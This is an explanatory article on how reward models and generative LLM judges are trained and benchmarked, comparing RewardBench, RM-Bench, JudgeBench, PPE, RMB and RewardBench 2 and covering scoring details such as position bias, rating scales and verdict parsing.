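# Benchmarks for evaluating reward models and generative judges

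## Reward models, generative judges and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a score to a language model's output. A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that writes a verdict on which of two responses is better, or a mark for a single response. AI developers use both to train and evaluate language models. Benchmarks for reward models and judges are collections of comparisons, each with an answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, so anyone can count how often a model agrees with those answers.

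### What automatic scorers are for

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. This works well on tasks that need no learned scorer because a short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against tests. But many tasks have no exact checker. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend).

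Human judgement is the obvious substitute, and it was long the gold standard for conversation. But it neither scales nor reproduces well, as Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. As an example of the scale involved, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small chat models for up to 1,200 steps on batches of 1,024, so a single full run needed more than a million scores.

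Researchers call the language model whose outputs need scoring the policy. The best-known way to train a policy on a learned score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which of each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally they train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

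$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from the first phase. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without it the policy could drift towards text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where the scores mean little. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that here the developers have to learn the environment from preference data. Any error in it becomes part of what the policy is optimising.

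A generative judge can fill the same role. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based training, in which a judge assesses a response against a list of explicit criteria and the results are combined into one reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) presents a model for Indian languages whose developers trained their own judge to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checker.

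Scorers are also useful for selecting responses without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the scorer assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the system returns the response with the highest reward, $\arg\max_j r_j$. *JURIST* (2026) applies this kind of selection to code, with a judge that reasons about candidate programs and picks one.

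The remaining use is evaluation. A judge compares two models' responses to the same prompts, and the share of prompts on which a model wins is used in place of a human panel's verdict. A team may well use one judge for all of these purposes. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *J1* that judging is part of every stage of development, from training to inference to the final benchmark.

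### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

A scalar reward model is built from an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training it is awkward because preference data contain no target numbers, only records that someone preferred one response (the chosen one) to another (the rejected one).

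The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose a reward model gives two responses 2.0 and 1.0. Then $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73.

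Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

and the developers minimise its average over the dataset. If the response with 2.0 is the chosen one, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If people in fact chose the other, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order.

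These formulas use only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 0.73, and Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So a reward of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another is no reason to think the first response is better. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists this among the weaknesses of such models. A fair test therefore compares responses to the same prompt.

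There is a second way to get a numerical reward, and it involves no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

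where the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no reinforcement learning.

DPO training produces a policy that is also an implicit reward model. Suppose the policy assigns response A a log-probability of −40 where the reference model assigns −45, and response B −50 where the reference assigns −48. The log ratios are 5 and −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2 (leaving out the shared term), and the predicted probability of preferring A is about 0.67. Testing a DPO model this way also requires the reference model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes explicit and implicit reward models as almost identical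 in definition, but their performance can differ. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, found that DPO models varied more in performance and generalised poorly to existing preference test sets.

### Generative judges

A generative judge gives its verdict as text, so it needs no new layer. An answer-only judge outputs only the verdict, such as the letter of the better response. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first.

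*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other says that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. A language model not trained as a judge considered criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, and picked the second response for its detail. A version trained to judge picked the first, on the ground that the user had asked for two species and the second response named three. Both models wrote out their reasons, so reasoning alone does not explain why their choices differed.

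To train a reasoning judge with reinforcement learning, developers give it pairs of responses in which the better one is known. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict. In the basic scheme of Whitehouse and colleagues, a correct verdict receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, and training makes the judge more likely to write the texts that ended in correct verdicts. The reward depends only on the verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that it therefore credits every token of the reasoning equally, whether or not the token belongs to the decisive step.

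Judges can also be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise judge reads two responses together and picks one, while a pointwise judge scores a single response. The scalar reward models described above are pointwise. A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places (position bias), a problem pointwise judges avoid because they see only one response. Pairwise judging is also slower inside a training loop. Ranking eight responses to one prompt takes 28 pairwise calls if every response is compared with every other, but only eight pointwise calls.

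Liu and colleagues mainly used pointwise judges for this reason, which gave whole-number marks from 0 to 9. Because whole numbers are coarse, they used the average of the possible marks as the reward, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if a judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4.

### What a test item contains

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, from items that each contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Here is one of the shorter items from LLMBar, a test set by Zeng and colleagues that RewardBench incorporated.

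| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a syntactic inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." |
| Response 1 | "The trees were not covered with snow." |
| Response 2 | "Covered with snow were the trees." |
| Label | Response 2 is better (chosen); response 1 is rejected |

In the original dataset, this item's prompt asked the model to "invert" the sentence, and the preferred response was "The snow was covered with trees." Zeng and colleagues found the request ambiguous, so they rewrote the prompt and replaced the second response with a real inversion. They discarded other items, including one that asked for a yes-or-no question and paired "Did you have lunch today?" with "Did you attend the meeting?" Choosing between those two is a matter of taste, so a label for that pair can't serve as a right answer.

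A judgment is correct if it favours the chosen response over the rejected one. A scalar reward model must give the chosen response a higher score, but the margin doesn't matter, so 2.0 against 1.0 counts the same as 1.01 against 1.00. A DPO model must give it a higher log ratio, a pointwise judge must give it a higher mark, and a pairwise judge must name it. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs judged correctly, and random guessing gets 50%. A reasoning judge gets full credit for a correct verdict even if its argument is poor.

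### Testing the scorer before the policy

A reward model is meant to produce a better policy, so a direct test is to train a policy with it. One reason to test it on stored comparisons instead is that training takes a lot of time and hardware. A full policy run took Liu and colleagues about 120 hours on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, plus another four machines to host the judge when it was a reasoning judge. Their test set for the judges had 738 examples. For the same reason, *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-N selection but only 17 with reinforcement learning.

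The other reason to test reward models separately is that a trained policy is poor evidence about the reward model behind it. A bad policy may be the fault of the reward model, but it may equally be the fault of the starting model, the training prompts or the learning rate. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers documented and evaluated policies extensively but paid far less attention to reward models, which the usual chat evaluations tested only indirectly. A separate test isolates the reward model, but it is still a proxy for performance in use. Malik and colleagues hold that a good benchmark should predict that performance, which has to be checked empirically because the design of the items can't guarantee it.

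Test data are in-distribution for a judge if they come from the same source as its training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Mahan and colleagues, for example, trained judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 response pairs, then tested them in-distribution on a held-back part of UltraFeedback and out-of-distribution on RewardBench. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench as out-of-distribution tests for the judge it trains. The same benchmark can be out-of-distribution for one judge and in-distribution for another whose developers trained on similar data. The distinction matters because a policy's responses change as it learns, so the judge soon has to score text that its training data did not contain. Mahan and colleagues proposed generative judges partly because, they argue, scalar reward models are accurate on familiar data but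 struggle to generalise beyond it.

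## Choosing a benchmark by how its labels are made

Two reward models can tie on one benchmark and score far apart on another. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compare 21 models in *Diffusion Reward Models*, and two of them, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, both score 76.7% on RewardBench 2. On a set of response pairs that ordinary users voted on, the Nemotron model agrees with 64.2% of the votes, while the QRM model agrees with 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

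Part of the explanation is probably that the two tests define "better" differently. The chosen response may be the one people preferred or the one that passed a correctness check. It may also be better by construction, because the benchmark's makers arranged for the other response to contain a flaw. Most benchmarks mix these kinds of label, which a single overall score can hide.

### Human preference

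*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has the largest set of human labels among the main benchmarks. One of PPE's two halves consists of 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, though over half the prompts are in English. Because users wrote the prompts, the set is closer to everyday use than exam questions are. A new set can also be collected at any time, which helps if the old one leaks into training data.

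Votes are the right labels for a judge that has to predict what users will like. But people disagree, and this limits how high any judge can score. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators prefers the more popular response in each pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

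and 63% agreement corresponds to $q \approx 0.755$. So even a judge that always picked the more popular response would match only about three votes in four. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older preference test sets lower still, at 60 to 70%. A score of 70% on votes may be close to the best possible, while 70% on arithmetic would be poor. The best model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues reaches 70.6% on PPE's votes.

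This disagreement is often more than a difference of degree. Wang and colleagues also examined MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments of each pair, and found that annotators preferred different responses in 45.6% of the pairs. When judging only harmlessness, the annotators agreed fully on 87% of the pairs, so votes are more dependable on some questions than on others.

A more serious objection is that voters can agree and still be wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowd workers short of time cannot reliably check difficult code or mathematics, and may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds plausible. It proposes that judges first consider whether a response attempts what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If a user asks for Spain's capital, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but does not attempt an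 answer, and "Madrid" should beat both, regardless of style. A judge that violates this order can still score well against human votes if the voters violated it too.

Collecting votes for every kind of request is also expensive, so some benchmarks use labels from a language model instead. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for *RMB*, which has over 18,000 pairs. They thought RewardBench covered too few kinds of task, so they defined 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. About 3,200 prompts came from real users, mostly through WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The responses came from 14 language models.

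GPT-4 supplied the labels. For each prompt, it listed five features a good response should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different scores and kept only pairs less than 2.5 points apart, to avoid easy comparisons. They also built lists in which a judge must rank one winner above at least two losers, to mimic best-of-N selection. The harmlessness labels allow for degrees, so one of two harmless responses may still be labeled better because it deals better with a person who mentions self-harm.

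Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. That is respectable given how much people disagree with each other, but an RMB score still partly measures agreement with GPT-4. GPT-4o came first in RMB's original ranking, which may reflect skill or preferences it shares with GPT-4, a closely related model. Frick and colleagues kept language-model labels out of PPE to avoid this kind of bias.

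### Checkable correctness

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to address the problem of mistaken voters. They started from difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and used a program to mark the answers. They discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and from the rest they made pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. Because the same model wrote both responses, a judge can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

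Automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format. A judge could then pick out the response labeled wrong by its odd format. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers, and dropped every response for which its grade differed from the checker's.

The resulting set has only 350 pairs. The 154 knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, and the 98 reasoning and 56 mathematics pairs come from LiveBench, which adds new questions regularly. The remaining 42 use programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, so each coding pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the coding score. The pairs may also be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because the set deliberately uses questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. Wang and colleagues mention a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude, which is better for testing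 a GPT-4o judge.

PPE's other half applies the same idea on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and collected 32 responses to each, for a total of 81,760. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, one of four small or medium-sized models from 2024. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. This removed trivially easy prompts and multiple-choice questions where the few correct responses might be lucky guesses supported by nonsensical reasoning. With 32 responses per prompt, a developer can see whether a reward model keeps finding correct responses as it chooses from more of them, or starts to pick bad ones that happen to score well.

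Labels produced by a program don't depend on anyone's taste, and a judge can in principle score 100%. However, the program usually checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number by a bad argument is still labeled as the better one. A more awkward limit is that these benchmarks contain only tasks that a program can check, which are the ones that least need a learned judge. Using them to choose a judge for open-ended work assumes that the skill carries over.

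### Flaws inserted on purpose

Lambert and colleagues wanted RewardBench to avoid the limit that annotator disagreement puts on accuracy with preference data. They looked for pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Many pairs contrast a good response with a deliberately defective one. In the programming pairs, for example, the chosen response is working code and the rejected one is a buggy version.

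RewardBench has 2,985 pairs: 358 in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) swaps the Safety and Reasoning counts, but the subset sizes that Lambert and colleagues list add up to the numbers given here. Nearly all of RewardBench's prompts come from existing datasets.

The easier chat pairs use a cruder standard of quality. In 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one response and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the other. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that a reward model can pass such a test by learning to recognize a powerful model's writing style. It would then fail when a strong model writes something fluent but false.

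RM-Bench uses GPT-4o for both responses in most pairs. In the chat domain, a long prompt with many examples induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good responses, and human annotators confirmed the errors. One correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The flawed version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. A third response makes the same mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longest response scored highest despite containing it.

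Only part of RM-Bench works this way. For mathematics and code, much as in JudgeBench, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several responses from GPT-4o and kept one that passed the check and one that failed, so the errors are ones the model made by itself.

RM-Bench's new feature is its control for style. It has 1,327 prompts (129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code), each with a chosen and a rejected response. Each response has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

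| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In the easy comparisons, the better response is also more elaborate in style. In the normal ones, the styles match, and in the hard ones, the worse response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would average 50% overall.

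Real models have come close to this pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a scalar reward model that scored 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, as in the hard comparisons, the model usually scored it higher, which is not apparent from its mediocre average of 67.6%.

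The grid is a stronger test of length bias in chat than in code. Concise chat responses in the chosen set average 40 tokens, compared with 423 for the Markdown versions. For code the averages are 503 and 664, because code can't be shortened much without changing the program. A small gap between easy and hard scores on code is therefore weak evidence that a model is not biased toward longer responses.

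When a flaw is inserted deliberately, the tester knows what the judge missed. Frick and colleagues think this method has a serious drawback, because the benchmark's makers determine what the errors look like, while a reward model used in training will have to score errors that nobody planned. This objection seems right about RM-Bench's chat pairs, which were made by inserting one error into a correct text, but it applies much less to the mathematics and code pairs.

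### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues had a different complaint, that earlier benchmarks reused prompts. RM-Bench takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, and RewardBench also uses some AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval is also a popular test for finished policies. If a team chooses a reward model on those prompts, trains a policy with it and evaluates the policy on AlpacaEval, any agreement between the two results may be partly due to the shared prompts.

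About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 common language model evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. They collected responses from 20 models, along with some written by people.

The benchmark has six domains. Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a judge can detect false statements. Precise instruction following (160) tests whether it can detect a broken constraint, such as a ban on the letter "u". Mathematics has 183 prompts and safety has 450. Focus (495) compares a response that addresses the question with others that drift off topic. The 102 prompts in Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A judge should rate all of these above the wrong answers without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

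Outside Ties, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format. A judge that prefers the chosen response to any one rejected response 90% of the time would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

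RewardBench 2 labels its subsets in different ways. Programs check the constraints in precise instruction following, while a response in Factuality received a label only if two language models agreed. For Focus, the flawed responses come from a model answering a slightly altered prompt. RewardBench 2 deliberately avoids preference labels, on the grounds that other people's tastes are a questionable target to optimise for. This partly explains how a model can do well on RewardBench 2 and score near chance on the Arena votes.

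### Saturation and current scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The table shows early results, now of historical interest, and the highest scores in several comparisons from 2026. All figures are percentages, and the 2026 scores exclude systems that received extra information about individual test items.

| Benchmark | Score at release | Highest score in the 2026 comparisons | Model |
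|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.0 (2024) | 93.8 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
| RM-Bench | 70.1 (2024) | 96.0 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
| JudgeBench | GPT-4o slightly above 50 (2024) | 85.2 | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.2 (2025) | 85.0 | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B |

The 2026 RewardBench figure comes from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It is best read as a lower bound, since the paper's comparison leaves out the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family of scalar models. It also isn't quite comparable with the 89.0 from 2024, because Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. Without that section, the same model would have scored 90.8.

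Scores on RM-Bench have changed the most. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces the score of 96.0 for a Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs. That model gets 93.5% on the hard comparisons, where the best reward models of 2024 got 46.6%. So the strongest scalar models now rarely prefer a worse response because of its style, at least on these prompts. Smaller judges still have trouble with the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter judge that Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained in 2026 averages 75.7%.

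The other two results come from *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave a language model a written procedure for judging and a library of criteria and checking tools. With resources specific to each test item, such as reference answers or the output of a checker, its 27-billion-parameter version rose from 85.0% to 86.0% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.1% to 89.7% on JudgeBench. OpenRS, a rival system with a customised setup, reached 93.1% on JudgeBench. These higher scores are for an easier task, because a judge that has the reference answer mostly has to compare two answers instead of working out which one is right.

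Progress in general-purpose models accounts for much of the rise. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B as a judge without their procedure, and it scored 81.1% on RewardBench 2, 89.8% on RM-Bench and 80.8% on JudgeBench, well above the release-time scores in the table. Even stronger judges may exist, because the only closed models in their comparison, and in those by Wang and colleagues and by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

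A judge with a high average score can still be weak at a particular task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested a judge that applies learned criteria. The judge averaged 87.2% across three general benchmarks, barely above the 87.0% for the same model without the criteria and below the 90.3% for a Skywork model. But on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, the judge with criteria scored 81.9% and the Skywork model scored 64.1%, so a developer who needs a judge for that task would choose wrongly by relying on the average.

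Developers may also have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions correlated less strongly for other people's models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which they read as a possible sign of such tuning. Scores on RewardBench's Chat section in particular have little room to improve, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 gets 99.2% on it.

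Overall scores in different papers may not cover the same items. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an "overall" RewardBench score of 92.44% for the judge RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, but this score averages only safety, mathematics and code. It omits the chat sections, including Chat Hard, where many judges lose most of their points.

### From intended use to benchmark

The guide below covers judges that evaluate whole text responses. Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench test judgments about images, while ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution.

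| Intended use of the judge | Benchmark to start with | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which response users will like | PPE, human votes (16,038 pairs) | Disagreement between voters keeps scores low |
| Deciding which answer to a hard question is correct | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | Small, and perhaps unfair to GPT-4o |
| Picking the best of many samples from one policy | PPE, checkable half (2,555 prompts, 32 responses each) | Responses come from modest models of 2024 |
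| Scoring a policy that might learn to pad or decorate its answers | RM-Bench (1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each) | Read the hard score separately from the average |
| General-purpose reward for training | RewardBench 2 (1,865 prompts, mostly four responses each) | Contains no human votes |
| Everyday requests of many kinds, or degrees of harmlessness | RMB (over 18,000 pairs) | GPT-4 wrote the labels |
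| Comparison with results from 2024 and 2025 | RewardBench (2,985 pairs) | Too easy to rank the best models |

A judge used for several tasks needs testing on more than one of these benchmarks, preferably with different kinds of labels. RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes are a sensible first pair. Together they would have shown the difference between the QRM and Nemotron models that RewardBench 2 alone did not.

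## Running the comparisons and computing the score

A benchmark supplies prompts, responses and labels, but the tester decides how to present each comparison to the judge and how to score the output. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on JudgeBench with two prompts. It scored 50.9% when asked only for the better response, and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first and then analyse both responses. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% with the second prompt, so using the simpler prompt lowered GPT-4o's score almost as much as switching to the smaller model did.

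For this reason Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as a whole configuration: the model's weights, its chat template, the judging instructions, the decoding settings, the program that reads the verdict and the software that serves the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a different judge.

### Getting a verdict

For a scalar reward model, the tester formats the prompt and each response with the model's own chat template, runs the model to get one score per response, and compares the scores. The main risks are using the wrong template or too little numerical precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.03125 between 4 and 8. The scores of 4.48 and 4.47 in RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example would both become 4.46875. The code would then record an error if it requires the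 chosen score to be greater, or a success if it also accepts ties. If different responses often get exactly equal scores, the output layer probably needs higher precision.

A generative judge can either read all four responses to a RewardBench 2 prompt and name the best, or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Outside the Ties domain, naming the best takes 1,763 calls and rating takes 7,052. Malik and colleagues tried both and reported the better result for each model. This slightly favors generative judges, because picking the better of two noisy results tends to inflate the score, and scalar models got only one attempt.

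Judges also often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues split the point among the responses tied for the top rating, so a correct response earns 0.5 if it ties with one other, 0.33 if it ties with two, and 0.25 if it ties with all three. A judge that rates everything 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as random guessing. Without this rule, it would score 0% or 100%, depending on how the code breaks ties.

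Then a program has to extract the verdict from the judge's text. Usami and colleagues asked for only a small JSON object, but one model, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 outputs in Markdown code fences, which their parser rejected. Counting those outputs as wrong would cap the model's score at 65.5%, however good its judgment. Dropping them would leave a score based on the 401 correctly formatted comparisons, which may be easier than the rest. Usami and colleagues gave no score to any configuration with more than 1% invalid outputs. That rule also excluded a run of gpt-oss-20b with 33 invalid outputs, even though the model picked the chosen response 98% of the time under one of the two prompts.

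It is usually best to read the invalid outputs, fix the prompt or the parser, and rerun every item, because retrying only the failures gives the judge extra attempts on those items. A more lenient parser can also introduce errors. For example, one that takes the first capital A or B as the verdict will count "A closer look favours B" as a vote for A. Checking whether invalid outputs cluster in one subset is also useful. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some requests in their Safety domain. A low score there could therefore partly reflect the filter.

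### The numerical scale

The scale a pointwise judge uses can affect its marks even after they are converted to a common range, though testers often assume it doesn't. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark the same responses on 13 scales with the same criteria, then converted all the marks to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average was 97.4 on a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and 89.9 on a deliberately odd scale of 0.74 to 1.48. Across six benchmarks, switching from the 0-to-5 scale to the other 12 moved 14.2% of individual marks by more than 10 points.

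The largest shifts came from judges not using the top of the scale. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of responses exactly 7.0, apparently because it is a round number near the top. A 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100, whereas the most common score on the 0-to-5 scale was the maximum, which converts to 100.

Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response made its marks much more consistent across scales on mathematics problems. On MATH-500, the share of marks on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, so the instruction only partly solves the problem when quality is a matter of degree.

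Models differ greatly in how much their marks change with the scale. Between the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 scales, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's marks moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher mark, so marks can shift without changing a benchmark score. If a new scale lowers every mark by 8 points, for example, no verdict changes. Gemma-3-4B's marks moved by more than 10 points on 88.0% of items, yet its AUROC was 0.875, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher mark than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 87.5% of the time.

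A scale harms comparisons more when many responses receive the same mark, because the marks then cannot separate them. GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of responses the maximum mark on the 0-to-5 scale. The probability-weighted average mark described earlier for training also helps here, because it can separate two responses that both receive a 5. A tester who compares average marks between policies, or rejects responses below a fixed mark, needs to keep the scale constant.

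### Both orders of presentation

Position bias is large in some pairwise judges. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 judges on 500 pairs with human labels. They showed each pair with the chosen response first, then swapped the two and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 52.8% of its correct verdicts, Qwen3-8B 45.8% and Kimi-K2-Instruct 25.4%. DeepSeek-R1, the most stable, still lost 7.9%.

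This measure detects a bias toward the first response but can miss a bias toward the second, because a judge that favours the second response starts with few correct verdicts and tends to keep them after the swap. Some of the changes may also be random rather than caused by the swap. A tester can estimate how many by running the same order twice.

Showing every pair in both orders avoids the first problem. For pair $i$, let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the chosen response when it comes first, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i$ be the same for the order in which it comes second. Over $n$ pairs,

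$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i+s_i), \qquad \text{position-consistent accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i s_i$$

The second formula gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders. If the judge never declares a tie, this score is lower than the first by exactly half the share of pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order. For example, a judge with 80% pairwise accuracy that changes its choice on 20% of pairs has a position-consistent accuracy of 70%.

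The table gives the scores of judges that ignore the content altogether.

| Judge's behaviour | Pairwise accuracy | Position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin on every call | 50% | 25% |
| Gives each response a random but fixed score | 50% | 50% |

If the chosen response is always shown first, a judge that always picks the first response scores 100%. Randomizing the order for each item lowers that judge's expected score to 50% and requires half as many calls as running both orders, but testers can't see whether individual verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped.

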